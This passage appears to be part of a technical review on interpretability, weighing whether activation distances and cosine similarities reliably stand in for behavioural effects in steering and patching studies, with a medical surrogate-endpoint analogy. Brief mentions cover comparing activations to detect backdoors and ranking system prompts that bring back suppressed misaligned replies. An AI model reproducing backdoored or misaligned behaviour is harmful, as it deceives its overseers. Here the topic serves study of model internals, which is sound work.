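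Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that steering vectors in trained models can be similar to one another and still have little effect on behaviour. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong answer, and tried to steer the models to mention the cue in their reasoning. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, far above the range of about ±0.02 expected for random directions. Even so, steering had almost no effect on two of the three datasets and only a small effect on the third.

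Steering was more effective in Gemma-3 12B, where the researchers compared four ways of building a vector. Two methods averaged differences between activations, and two used gradient descent to find a vector that made chosen sentences more likely. The vectors built by averaging were almost at right angles to those built by gradient descent, with cosine similarities between −0.03 and 0.03. But on MMLU questions, all four methods raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points.

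These two findings match less closely than they seem to, because Nguyen, Cox and colleagues measured the angles for vectors built on a different dataset, GPQA, at layer 15. In that setting, one of the averaging methods raised the share by only about 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. Vectors can look interchangeable because none of them has much effect. It is plausible that orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, but the evidence is less direct than it appears from the MMLU figures.

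Steering vectors can also differ at the point where researchers add them but have similar effects later in the network. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, each at a single layer, to improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained at many different layers gave similar gains in accuracy over six benchmarks. The change an early vector caused at a later layer was nearly at right angles to the vector trained at that layer. By the final layer, however, the average changes caused by vectors from every layer except the last had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

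The vector trained at the last layer was the exception, with a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. It still closed more than half the gap in accuracy between the base model and full training. Much of its effect came from making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without any steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Two interventions can therefore produce similar accuracy by different means, and whether their behaviour counts as similar depends on the measure.

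Orthogonal replacements are not always available. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither matched the original's accuracy. This is consistent with the linear argument. If $v$ has no component in directions that don't affect the later layers, every vector with the same first-order effect has a positive dot product with $v$, so none can be orthogonal to it.

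### Agreement among training examples

Cosine similarity is more useful for checking the examples behind a steering vector. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, they used 250 questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtracted the second answer's layer-13 activation from the first's. They averaged these differences to get the steering vector, then measured how much it changed the logit difference between the two answers to each of 500 other questions.

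Steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions to their average. Low similarity is therefore a useful warning that steering may move answers the wrong way. Overall, about a third of answers did so, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Part of the link with effect size may come from the length of the vectors. Suppose every difference $\delta_i$ has length 1 and their average is $s$. Then

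$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\delta_i, s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\delta_i \cdot s}{\|s\|} = \|s\|$$

so poor agreement automatically produces a shorter steering vector. Two differences at right angles, for example, average to a vector of length 0.71. In most of their experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues added each vector at its original length, which gave behaviours with poor agreement a weaker push. The share of answers that moved the wrong way is better evidence, since lengthening a vector changes the size of a small effect but not usually its direction.

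Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports statistically significant rank correlations between agreement and both outcomes. It uses the same model and datasets, so it does not independently confirm the result. It also shows that the individual differences tend to be longer for behaviours that are easier to steer, which makes it harder to separate the role of length from that of direction.

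Agreement among the examples used to build a steering vector does not mean that finished vectors will agree with each other. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built vectors for each behaviour using seven styles of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no style was clearly better, and all seven tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours.

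### Why some comparisons work

Kwon and colleagues compared every system prompt with the same average activation $\mu$, which probably explains much of their success in predicting suppressed behaviour. If the activations $h$ have similar lengths, $\cos(h,\mu)$ is roughly proportional to $h\cdot\mu$, the position of $h$ along one fixed direction. That direction comes from the setting in which the model learned the behaviour, so it is likely to be relevant. In the backdoor and ambiguous-word studies, the researchers compared activations only with each other, and the distance between two arbitrary activations has no such link to a behaviour.

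Averaging over questions also helps, because the last activation before a reply reflects the question as much as the system prompt. If each question adds independent variation, averaging over 25 questions divides the standard deviation of that variation by five. Using the same questions for every system prompt helps too, since a question that raises all the scores equally does not change their order. But averaging can also remove the relevant information. Two replies can differ at every token and still have nearly the same average activation, which may be one reason the backdoor comparisons failed.

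Comparisons at one layer are easier to interpret than comparisons across layers, where activations differ in length and in their largest dimensions. Scott and colleagues compared average distances from different depths, which doesn't show whether word pairs that are further apart at a given layer also have more different predictions. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues compared some vectors from layers as far apart as 7 and 41, although the layers in between would have transformed the earlier vector before it reached layer 41.

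Even at the same layer, however, similar vectors are not enough to show similar behaviour. When Nguyen, Cox and colleagues rebuilt one type of vector at layer 17 of Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for different cues had an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Steering had almost no effect in that model, but it was tested at other layers.

The successful studies also used distance to rank effects rather than to predict their size. A high rank correlation helps identify the system prompts most likely to bring back a behaviour, but no rule converts a cosine similarity of 0.9 into a rate of misaligned replies. The prompts ranged widely, from harmless instructions to explicit requests for bad advice, which makes ranking easier. Two prompts with almost equal scores could still produce quite different behaviour. None of these studies varied the reference point, averaging, layer and range of prompts separately,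 so the relative importance of these factors remains unclear.

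## When is an internal distance the right thing to measure?

An internal distance is the right measurement when the claim is about activations. Suppose a researcher claims that a model can build its usual activation for a word out of several fragments. Measuring the distance between the activation it builds and the usual one tests this claim directly. The next-word prediction is only indirect evidence, because a model could make the same prediction from a different activation.

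### Rebuilding a word from its fragments

Llama 2 7B normally receives "poor" as a single token, but a researcher can split it into "po" and "or" instead. Busigin and Pinter used such splits to find which parts of a model join fragments into words. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last fragment and the activation for the whole word, both taken at the second-to-last layer. The split of "poor" scores 0.91, so the model largely recovers the word. Splitting "error" into "err" and "or" scores only 0.48.

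They then copied activations from the "poor" run into the "error" run and checked whether the result came to resemble "poor". If $c$ is the cosine similarity to the model's usual activation for "poor", the patch's score is

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Over thousands of such pairs, the average similarity was 0.44 in the failed run and 0.91 in the successful one. Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) raised the failed run's average to 0.69. This closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component did.

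The two words in each of these pairs end in the same fragment, so the information that distinguishes them must come from the earlier fragment through attention. Other pairs shared their first fragment, as "folder" and "food" share "fo". For those pairs, the same attention patch closed 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the last fragment. They found both stages in all twelve models they tested, though some models spread them over more layers.

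Attention also carries information between whole words, so they repeated the attention patch on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Ordinary pairs have no single-token form, so they scored both kinds of pair by similarity to the successful run's activation. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words.

They also checked canonicity against the model's predictions. Across all splits, its rank correlation with the KL divergence from the whole word's prediction was −0.86. Splits in the top fifth for canonicity led to the same top token as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the bottom fifth. In every model, the correlation was strongest when canonicity was measured near the second-to-last layer and much weaker at the last one.

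These correlations don't show that a patch that raises canonicity also changes behaviour, so Busigin and Pinter also scored the two main patches by the model's output. For each measure, the table gives the share of the gap that each patch closed. The control patches use an activation from an unrelated word.

| Measure | Attention patch | Control | MLP patch | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicity | 53% | 8% | 52% | 12% |
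| KL divergence | 60% | 8% | 59% | 12% |
| Overlap in top five tokens | 46% | 1% | 44% | 6% |
| Same top token | 42% | 1% | 40% | 2% |

The patches therefore changed the predictions by roughly as much as they changed the activations, and Busigin and Pinter used canonicity alone for their other experiments. However, a model might handle a split word well through an activation unlike its usual one, and that would count as a partial failure under canonicity. This is a problem for the claim that the model failed to understand the word, but not for the claim that it failed to rebuild its usual activation.

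### Models whose output is an embedding

In some models, the behaviour to be measured is itself a similarity between vectors. The search model TAS-B has no next-token logits. It turns the query and each document into vectors, then ranks the documents by the dot product of each document's vector with the query's.

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted activation patching to this setting to study how TAS-B registers additional occurrences of a query term in a document. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they added "snowfall" to the end of one copy of a document and a filler word such as "a" to another, keeping the lengths equal. They ran the model on the lower-scoring version and patched in one activation at a time from the higher-scoring version. They scored each patch with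 the usual normalised ratio, using relevance scores in place of logit differences. In other experiments they removed query terms, so the original document scored higher and they patched its activations into the altered version.

They found that attention heads early in the model detect repeated tokens and pass this information to later heads, which use it to compute relevance. For each type of change, they kept only the 100 queries whose scores changed most. This keeps the ratio's denominator away from zero, but the results therefore describe queries for which the extra term has an unusually large effect on the score.

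Later studies extended the method. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) uses the same ratio to study retrieval in several languages and the effect of document length. *MechIR* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, compares models like TAS-B with cross-encoders, which read the query and document together and output a relevance score. When the researchers added query terms, several heads in a cross-encoder responded consistently, but the response in the TAS-B type of model was spread out, with no dominant head. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) traces the routes between components in a cross-encoder and finds a computation that resembles BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords.

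Even in a search model, the distance has to be the one the system uses. Suppose the query vector is (1, 0) and a patch changes a document's vector from (2, 1) to (2, 5). The document moves an L2 distance of 4, but its dot product with the query is still 2. A system that ranks by dot product would give it the same score, while one that ranks by cosine similarity would lower its score from 0.89 to 0.37. The distance between the old and new document vectors can therefore mislead here, as it does elsewhere. Users see only the order of the results, which changes only if one document's score passes another's.

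### Heads that encode a concept and heads that drive the answer

Patching and similarity can pick out different parts of the same model. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four models prompts with a few examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold, big → small", followed by a word to complete. They used seven relations, including antonyms and past tenses, and wrote each in three formats: English, another language such as French, and multiple choice. They then ranked every attention head in two ways.

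The researchers used activation patching to produce the causal ranking. They mismatched the examples in a prompt so that the relation disappeared, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The similarity ranking required no intervention. They computed the cosine similarity between each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs with the same relation were more similar, whatever their format.

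The table shows how many heads appeared near the top of both rankings. The last column gives the overlap expected among the top 100 if the rankings were unrelated.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The top-ranked heads were completely different, although the longer lists overlapped about three to seven times as much as expected by chance. The two properties are therefore related, but a researcher who used similarity to find the heads that drive the answer would have started with the wrong ones.

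Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top heads in each ranking to make steering vectors. They call the vectors from the causal ranking "function vectors" and those from the similarity ranking "concept vectors". To test the vectors, they wrote prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation. Without steering, the models tended to translate.

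For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. A function vector built from English prompts raised this by 56 percentage points. The one built from French prompts mainly raised French word fragments, and the one built from multiple-choice prompts raised an opening bracket by 53 points. The three concept vectors raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. In general, function vectors worked best when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. Concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem to strengthen a task that the prompt has already introduced.

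Patching within one format might have favoured heads tied to that format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore also patched activations from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. None of the top five concept-vector heads were among the five heads with the largest effects. But when the receiving prompt was multiple choice, the largest effect on probability was only 0.01 to 0.02, which makes those rankings less reliable.

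Whether similarity is the right criterion depends on the claim. Comparing outputs by similarity identified heads whose output stays similar when the prompt format changes, which patching did not find. Patching identified the heads that produce the answer, even though function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

### The expected output through a dormant pathway

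Output measures have blind spots too. An intervention can produce exactly the predicted answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for subspace patching, which replaces only an activation's component along a chosen direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from activation $a$ into activation $b$ gives

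$$b + (v\cdot a - v\cdot b)\,v$$

Their example is a network that copies its input. An input $x$ produces the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry does not affect the output. The second entry would affect it but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third entry carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose someone runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. If the patch copies the input's value, the output should change from 1 to 5.

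| Patch | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches give the right output, but the last one leaves the third entry unchanged. The two runs differ in the first entry. Because the direction combines the first two entries, the patch turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant second entry, which becomes 2 and adds 4 to the output.

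Embedding distance doesn't identify the misleading patch either. Natural activations in this network always have the form $(x, 0, x)$. The patch along the third entry, which uses the normal route, ends up 2.8 from the nearest natural activation, and the patch along (1, 1, 0) ends up 2.4 away. Distance correctly shows that both are unnatural, but the misleading patch is slightly closer.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The circuit for this task passes along whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP. Patching along this direction makes the model act as if the names had swapped places, even though earlier work had found that this MLP plays no significant part in the task. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8, which does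 carry the position information. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Site | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix discards. This matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions. If the direction carries the signal, removing a part that cannot affect the output should make little difference. That was the result in the residual stream, where no direction is disconnected from everything, so the part removed was the one that three important later heads do not read. In the MLP, removing the disconnected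 part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer.

They found the same pattern when they changed which fact GPT-2 XL recalled. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

### Is the dormant pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part.

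They show this with the copying network. Its third entry, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second, connected part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that plainly carries the signal keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

By the same calculation, the direction through the dormant entry keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. These figures depend on using the connected part at its reduced length. If we first rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, both directions keep their full effect, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The example is too small for either form of the test to work. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

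Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. They routinely see much higher rates in their own work, such as about 85% on one reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had argued for measuring the logit difference instead, because several components share the signal and three components with this effect would together reliably change the answer.

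The main disagreement is about what counts as the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the coordinates of the copying network makes the misleading direction look like the normal one. For GPT-2, they therefore assume that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is good evidence for their interpretation, because a random MLP cannot have learned anything about the order of names. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all the information at a token has to pass through, and checking how a direction works as well as its effect on the output.

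### Measuring how unnatural an intervention is

Ordinary interventions can also produce activations that the model never produces on its own. Grant and colleagues give a geometric reason. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, a patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem for every possible patch.

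They then tested three common methods on Llama-based models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patching learned subspaces. To measure how unnatural the results were, they used the earth mover's distance between natural activations $h_i$ and modified ones $\hat h_j$:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,\|h_i - \hat h_j\|$$

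Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total that moves from $h_i$ to $\hat h_j$. The EMD is the smallest average distance the natural activations must move to match the modified ones.

The distance between patched and natural activations measures something different from the distance between an activation before and after a patch. A patch meant to turn an Eiffel Tower activation into a Colosseum activation should move it a long way, so the useful comparison is between the patched activation and natural Colosseum activations. Grant and colleagues made this kind of comparison for each set of modified activations, using the distance between two natural sets as a baseline. For all three methods, the distance between modified and natural activations exceeded that baseline.

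They also computed the cosine and L2 distances to the nearest natural activation, the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations, and an estimate of how dense natural activations are at that point. These measures and the EMD still depend on the model's coordinates, so a few very large dimensions can dominate them.

A large divergence is harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of changes that leave the output unchanged. It can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, as in the small network where an intervention changed the answer from B to A by switching on a normally silent unit. The intervention looked successful from the output alone, but when Grant and colleagues moved the modified activation to the nearest point between natural class-A activations, the silent unit switched off and the answer no longer changed to A.

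### Training interventions to stay natural

Their remedy applies to methods that learn which subspace to patch. Such methods normally train only on behaviour, by rewarding a subspace if patching it produces the expected output. Grant and colleagues added a term that rewards natural activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

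where $\hat h$ is the patched activation and $h_{\text{CL}}$, the counterfactual latent, is the average of natural activations that already have the intended values. If a patch should produce "second name, plural", for example, the target comes from prompts where both are true. L2 and cosine distance are suitable here because the goal is to resemble a particular activation.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced the EMD without lowering the share of patches that produced the expected output. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the term alone produced more natural activations than training on behaviour, with an EMD along the relevant dimensions of 0.007 compared with 0.032. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.9% and 99.7% respectively.

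That difference mattered when Grant and colleagues trained a subspace on one group of classes and tested it on another. Subspaces trained with the new term transferred better. Across 30 training runs, the EMD during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. The runs included three types of training, so other differences between the types may account for part of this relationship. The transfer results come only from small artificial tasks.

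Averaging natural activations can produce an unnatural target. In the small network with the silent unit, any score above 0 means class A. The two natural class-A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), score 0.25 and 0.5, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0, so the network does not assign it to class A. Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

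### Combining distance and output

An internal distance can show that a patch rebuilt a particular representation or took the model outside its normal range, but determining what the model then did requires an output measure.

Grant and colleagues propose a test that uses both internal geometry and changes in output. It fits a flat surface through the modified activation's nearest natural neighbours and finds the point on that surface closest to the modified activation. The difference $v$ between the modified activation and this point is the unnatural part of the change. The researcher then adds $v$ to many natural activations and measures the largest change in output. If that change is below a chosen tolerance, the test classifies the divergence as harmless.

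Measuring the distance isolates the part of the change that needs checking, and comparing the outputs then shows whether that part affects behaviour. The test can still miss a hidden pathway if it covers too few kinds of context, because some interventions change the answer only in particular contexts.

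## How can a study check a distance measure before relying on it?

Measuring embedding distance in place of behaviour is similar to measuring a surrogate endpoint in a medical trial. Finding out whether a treatment helps patients live longer can take years, so many trials measure a surrogate instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Statisticians have worked out when a surrogate leads to the right conclusion, and most of their reasoning also applies to interventions on a model.

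### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition, now called the Prentice criterion, is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

where $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. Patients with the same value of the surrogate must have the same prospects whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome.

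A treatment can improve a surrogate measure while worsening the outcome that the measure stands for, as happened with two heart drugs. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors gave drugs of this class to hundreds of thousands of patients a year. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the two drugs with a placebo, using only patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment, and found that the drugs more than doubled the risk of death. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991) was 63 of 755 against 26 of 743.

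*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) uses this trial to illustrate an older warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Under its criteria, a surrogate must correlate strongly with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture its effect on the outcome. The heart drugs failed the second requirement, because they must also have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't reflect.

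*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows with a graph that a measure can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each group of patients and still be an invalid surrogate for it. As an invented example, suppose the outcome equals the surrogate in untreated patients and is twice the surrogate in treated ones. If treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 7, the average outcome rises from 10 to 14, so anyone who saw only the surrogate would get the direction of the effect wrong.

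### From patients to prompts

In an interpretability experiment, the intervention is the treatment, the embedding distance is the surrogate, and the change in output is the true outcome. The Prentice criterion requires that interventions with the same distance have the same effect on the output, apart from random variation. L2 distance fails this test in general. In the translation experiment, for example, the negation vector and random vectors of the same length had very different effects.

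A correlation across prompts run without an intervention doesn't meet the criterion either. In an unmodified model, prompts with similar activations may well lead to similar predictions, just as patients with fewer extra heartbeats were less likely to die. But an intervention can change an activation in ways that ordinary prompts do not, and the correlation may then no longer hold. This is why the study of split words needed patching results as well as correlations.

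The strict criterion is rarely practical even in medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited use. Statisticians have since developed methods that compare many trials to check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. DeMets and colleagues report that cancer patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, but that across 24 trials of one class of drugs, the correlation between the effects on tumour response and on survival was only 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89).

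Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this approach to AI products by asking whether changes in an automated test score predict changes in what users do. Schultzberg proves that the Prentice criterion can hold within every experiment even when effects on the surrogate give no information about effects on the outcome, and that the reverse is also possible. Researchers therefore have to compare interventions with each other. Medicine seldom has enough trials for this, but it is much easier in a language model because each new intervention takes only a few runs.

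### Choosing and running the test interventions

The researcher should first choose the behavioural metric, the distance, where to measure it, and the type of intervention, and decide what result would count as a pass. If they choose the behavioural metric after seeing the results, they can probably find one that agrees with the distance by luck. Other metrics are still worth recording, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a table with one row for each patching experiment and one column for each metric.

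Next, the researcher draws a random sample from all the interventions the study might run, and measures both the distance and the behavioural effect for each. If the sample contains only large distances, the researcher can't find interventions that have a small distance but a large behavioural effect. The sample also has to be large enough to analyse each layer separately. When there is no true relationship, a rank correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of interventions. With 50 interventions in a layer this is 0.14, so a measured correlation of 0.2 could easily be chance.

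Noise can also hide a real relationship. If random errors in the two measurements are independent, Schultzberg shows that the squared correlation shrinks to

$$r^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_D\,\kappa_E\,r^2_{\text{true}}$$

where $\kappa_D$ and $\kappa_E$ are the shares of the variation in measured distances and effects that reflect real differences between interventions. With shares of 0.8 and 0.5, a true value of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. Averaging over more prompts reduces this problem. Using the same prompts for both measurements can cause the opposite one, because a few unusual prompts may raise the distance and the effect together and so inflate the correlation.

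However, precise measurement doesn't make a proxy valid. Schultzberg tested whether a language model's ratings of headline informativeness predicted clicks across 183 experiments. The ratings and clicks were both measured fairly precisely, with shares of 0.93 and 0.74, but their squared correlation was only 0.023 after correcting for noise.

### Correlation within each layer

The researcher then computes the rank correlation between distance and effect, both for the whole sample and within each layer and component type. The whole-sample correlation can be very different from the correlations within these groups. The table shows an invented example in which someone ablates four attention heads in each of three layers and records the fall in the logit difference.

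| Layer | L2 distances of the four heads | Falls in logit difference, in the same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 |
| 15 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.4, 1.2 | 0 |
| 25 | 21, 22, 23, 24 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.1, 2.3 | 0 |
| All twelve heads | | | 0.90 |

The pooled correlation of 0.90 arises only because later layers have both larger distances and larger effects. Within a layer, distance gives no information about which head has the larger effect. Ranking the heads by layer number alone would give a correlation of 0.95.

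The covariance between distance $D$ and effect $E$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(D,E) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(D,E \mid \text{layer})\big]}_{\text{within layers}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[D \mid \text{layer}],\, \mathbb{E}[E \mid \text{layer}]\big)}_{\text{between layers}}$$

In the example, the within-layer part is zero, so the between-layer part is the whole covariance. Real models could easily produce this pattern, since activation norms often grow with depth. Mixing component types can have the same effect, because an MLP often adds a larger update than a single attention head. Pooling layers can also hide a useful distance, for instance when the distance ranks heads well within each layer but later layers have larger distances and smaller effects.

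Schultzberg warns about the same error in product testing. In one simulation, two types of product change had squared correlations of 0.72 and 0.02, and pooling them gave 0.27, far from both values. A decision rule based on the pooled data was supposed to keep harmful changes below 5% of those it approved, but for the type with the weak correlation, 10.6% of approved changes were harmful. Schultzberg therefore advises choosing the groups before estimating anything.

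Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, found a possible example in Gemma 4 31B of a measure that helps identify important heads across layers but not within one. It is an attention score rather than a distance, and it measures how strongly a head attends to other occurrences of the same word in English text. Among 192 heads in six layers, four of the five that mattered most on a set of symbol-processing tasks ranked in the top 38 for this score, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. But among the 32 heads of layer 26, those with higher scores tended to cause less damage when removed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Bektursun measured the damage within layer 26 on a different task, controlling a simulated robot.

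### Finding the largest effects

A good overall correlation can coexist with poor results for the few interventions that matter most, as it did for the large errors in Yoo's experiment. The researcher should therefore also measure recall, the share of the truly largest effects that appear near the top of the distance ranking:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ largest effects found in the top } m \text{ by distance}}{k}$$

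If the distance is unrelated to the size of the effect, the expected recall is $m$ divided by the total number of interventions, so a shortlist of the top 10% would contain about 10% of the largest effects.

Recall has the same pooling problem as correlation. In the invented example, the four heads with the largest distances also have the four largest effects, so recall is 100%. Within each layer, however, the top two heads by distance include only one of the two with the largest effects, so recall is 50%, the same as expected from choosing at random.

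### New prompts and another model

Finally, the researcher repeats the test on new prompts and on another model. This matters most if they tried several layers or distances and kept the best, because its advantage may be partly luck. If the distance is supposed to predict the size of an effect, they should use the original data to fit a rule that converts distance to effect size, then apply that rule unchanged to the new data. The measured effects, plotted against the predicted ones, should lie around a line through zero with a slope of 1.

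Evidence that a distance measure works for one type of intervention may not apply to another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease, but combined hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol and increases heart disease. Similarly, a distance measure that ranks ablations well by behavioural effect still needs a separate test before a study uses it to rank steering vectors.

### Matched controls

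Researchers often compare a component with a control to support a claim that the component is special. If the control makes a smaller change to the activations, the comparison may show only that larger changes have larger effects. A matched control is similar to the component in the property that might explain the difference, such as the size of that change.

Bektursun's robot experiment shows how much the choice of property matters. The robot's controller used layer 26 of Gemma, with its weights unchanged, between small trained input and output parts. The controller succeeded in 63.3% of 30 attempts. Zeroing head 28 reduced the success rate to 10.0%, a fall of 53.3 percentage points. The table compares that fall with the results of zeroing other heads in the layer.

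| Control heads | Average fall in success (points) | Head 28's fall divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Original control, head 5 | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| Three heads closest in activation norm | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Three heads closest in output-projection norm | 45.6 | 1.2 |

The activation norm is the length of a head's activation. The output-projection norm is the overall size of the weights that convert this activation into an update to the residual stream. If the activation is $a$ and the weights are $W_O$, zeroing the head changes the residual stream by an L2 distance of

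$$\|W_O\,a\| \le \|W_O\|\,\|a\|$$

Matching on $\|a\|$ alone leaves out the weights. When Bektursun matched on the size of the weights, head 28 no longer stood out clearly. Bektursun matched on $\|a\|$ and the size of the weights separately, and matching on $\|W_O\,a\|$ would be a more direct control.

This result doesn't establish that the size of the weights explains the head's importance. Three heads did more damage than head 28 when removed, and two of them, heads 18 and 25, were among the three controls in the last row. Removing them caused falls of 60.0 and 56.7 points, so the third control must have caused a fall of only about 20. In a regression across all 32 heads, output-projection norm did not significantly predict the damage. With 30 attempts, each success rate has a standard error of up to 9 points. Across five separately trained controllers, the fall from removing head 28 averaged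 1.82 times the fall from removing head 5, and the controller in the table had the highest ratio. A study that relies on matched controls should use more than three and report each one's effect, since an average can hide differences this large.

Size is also not the only property worth matching, as the improved random baseline for GPT-2 showed by matching the covariance of real activations.

### Screening and evidence

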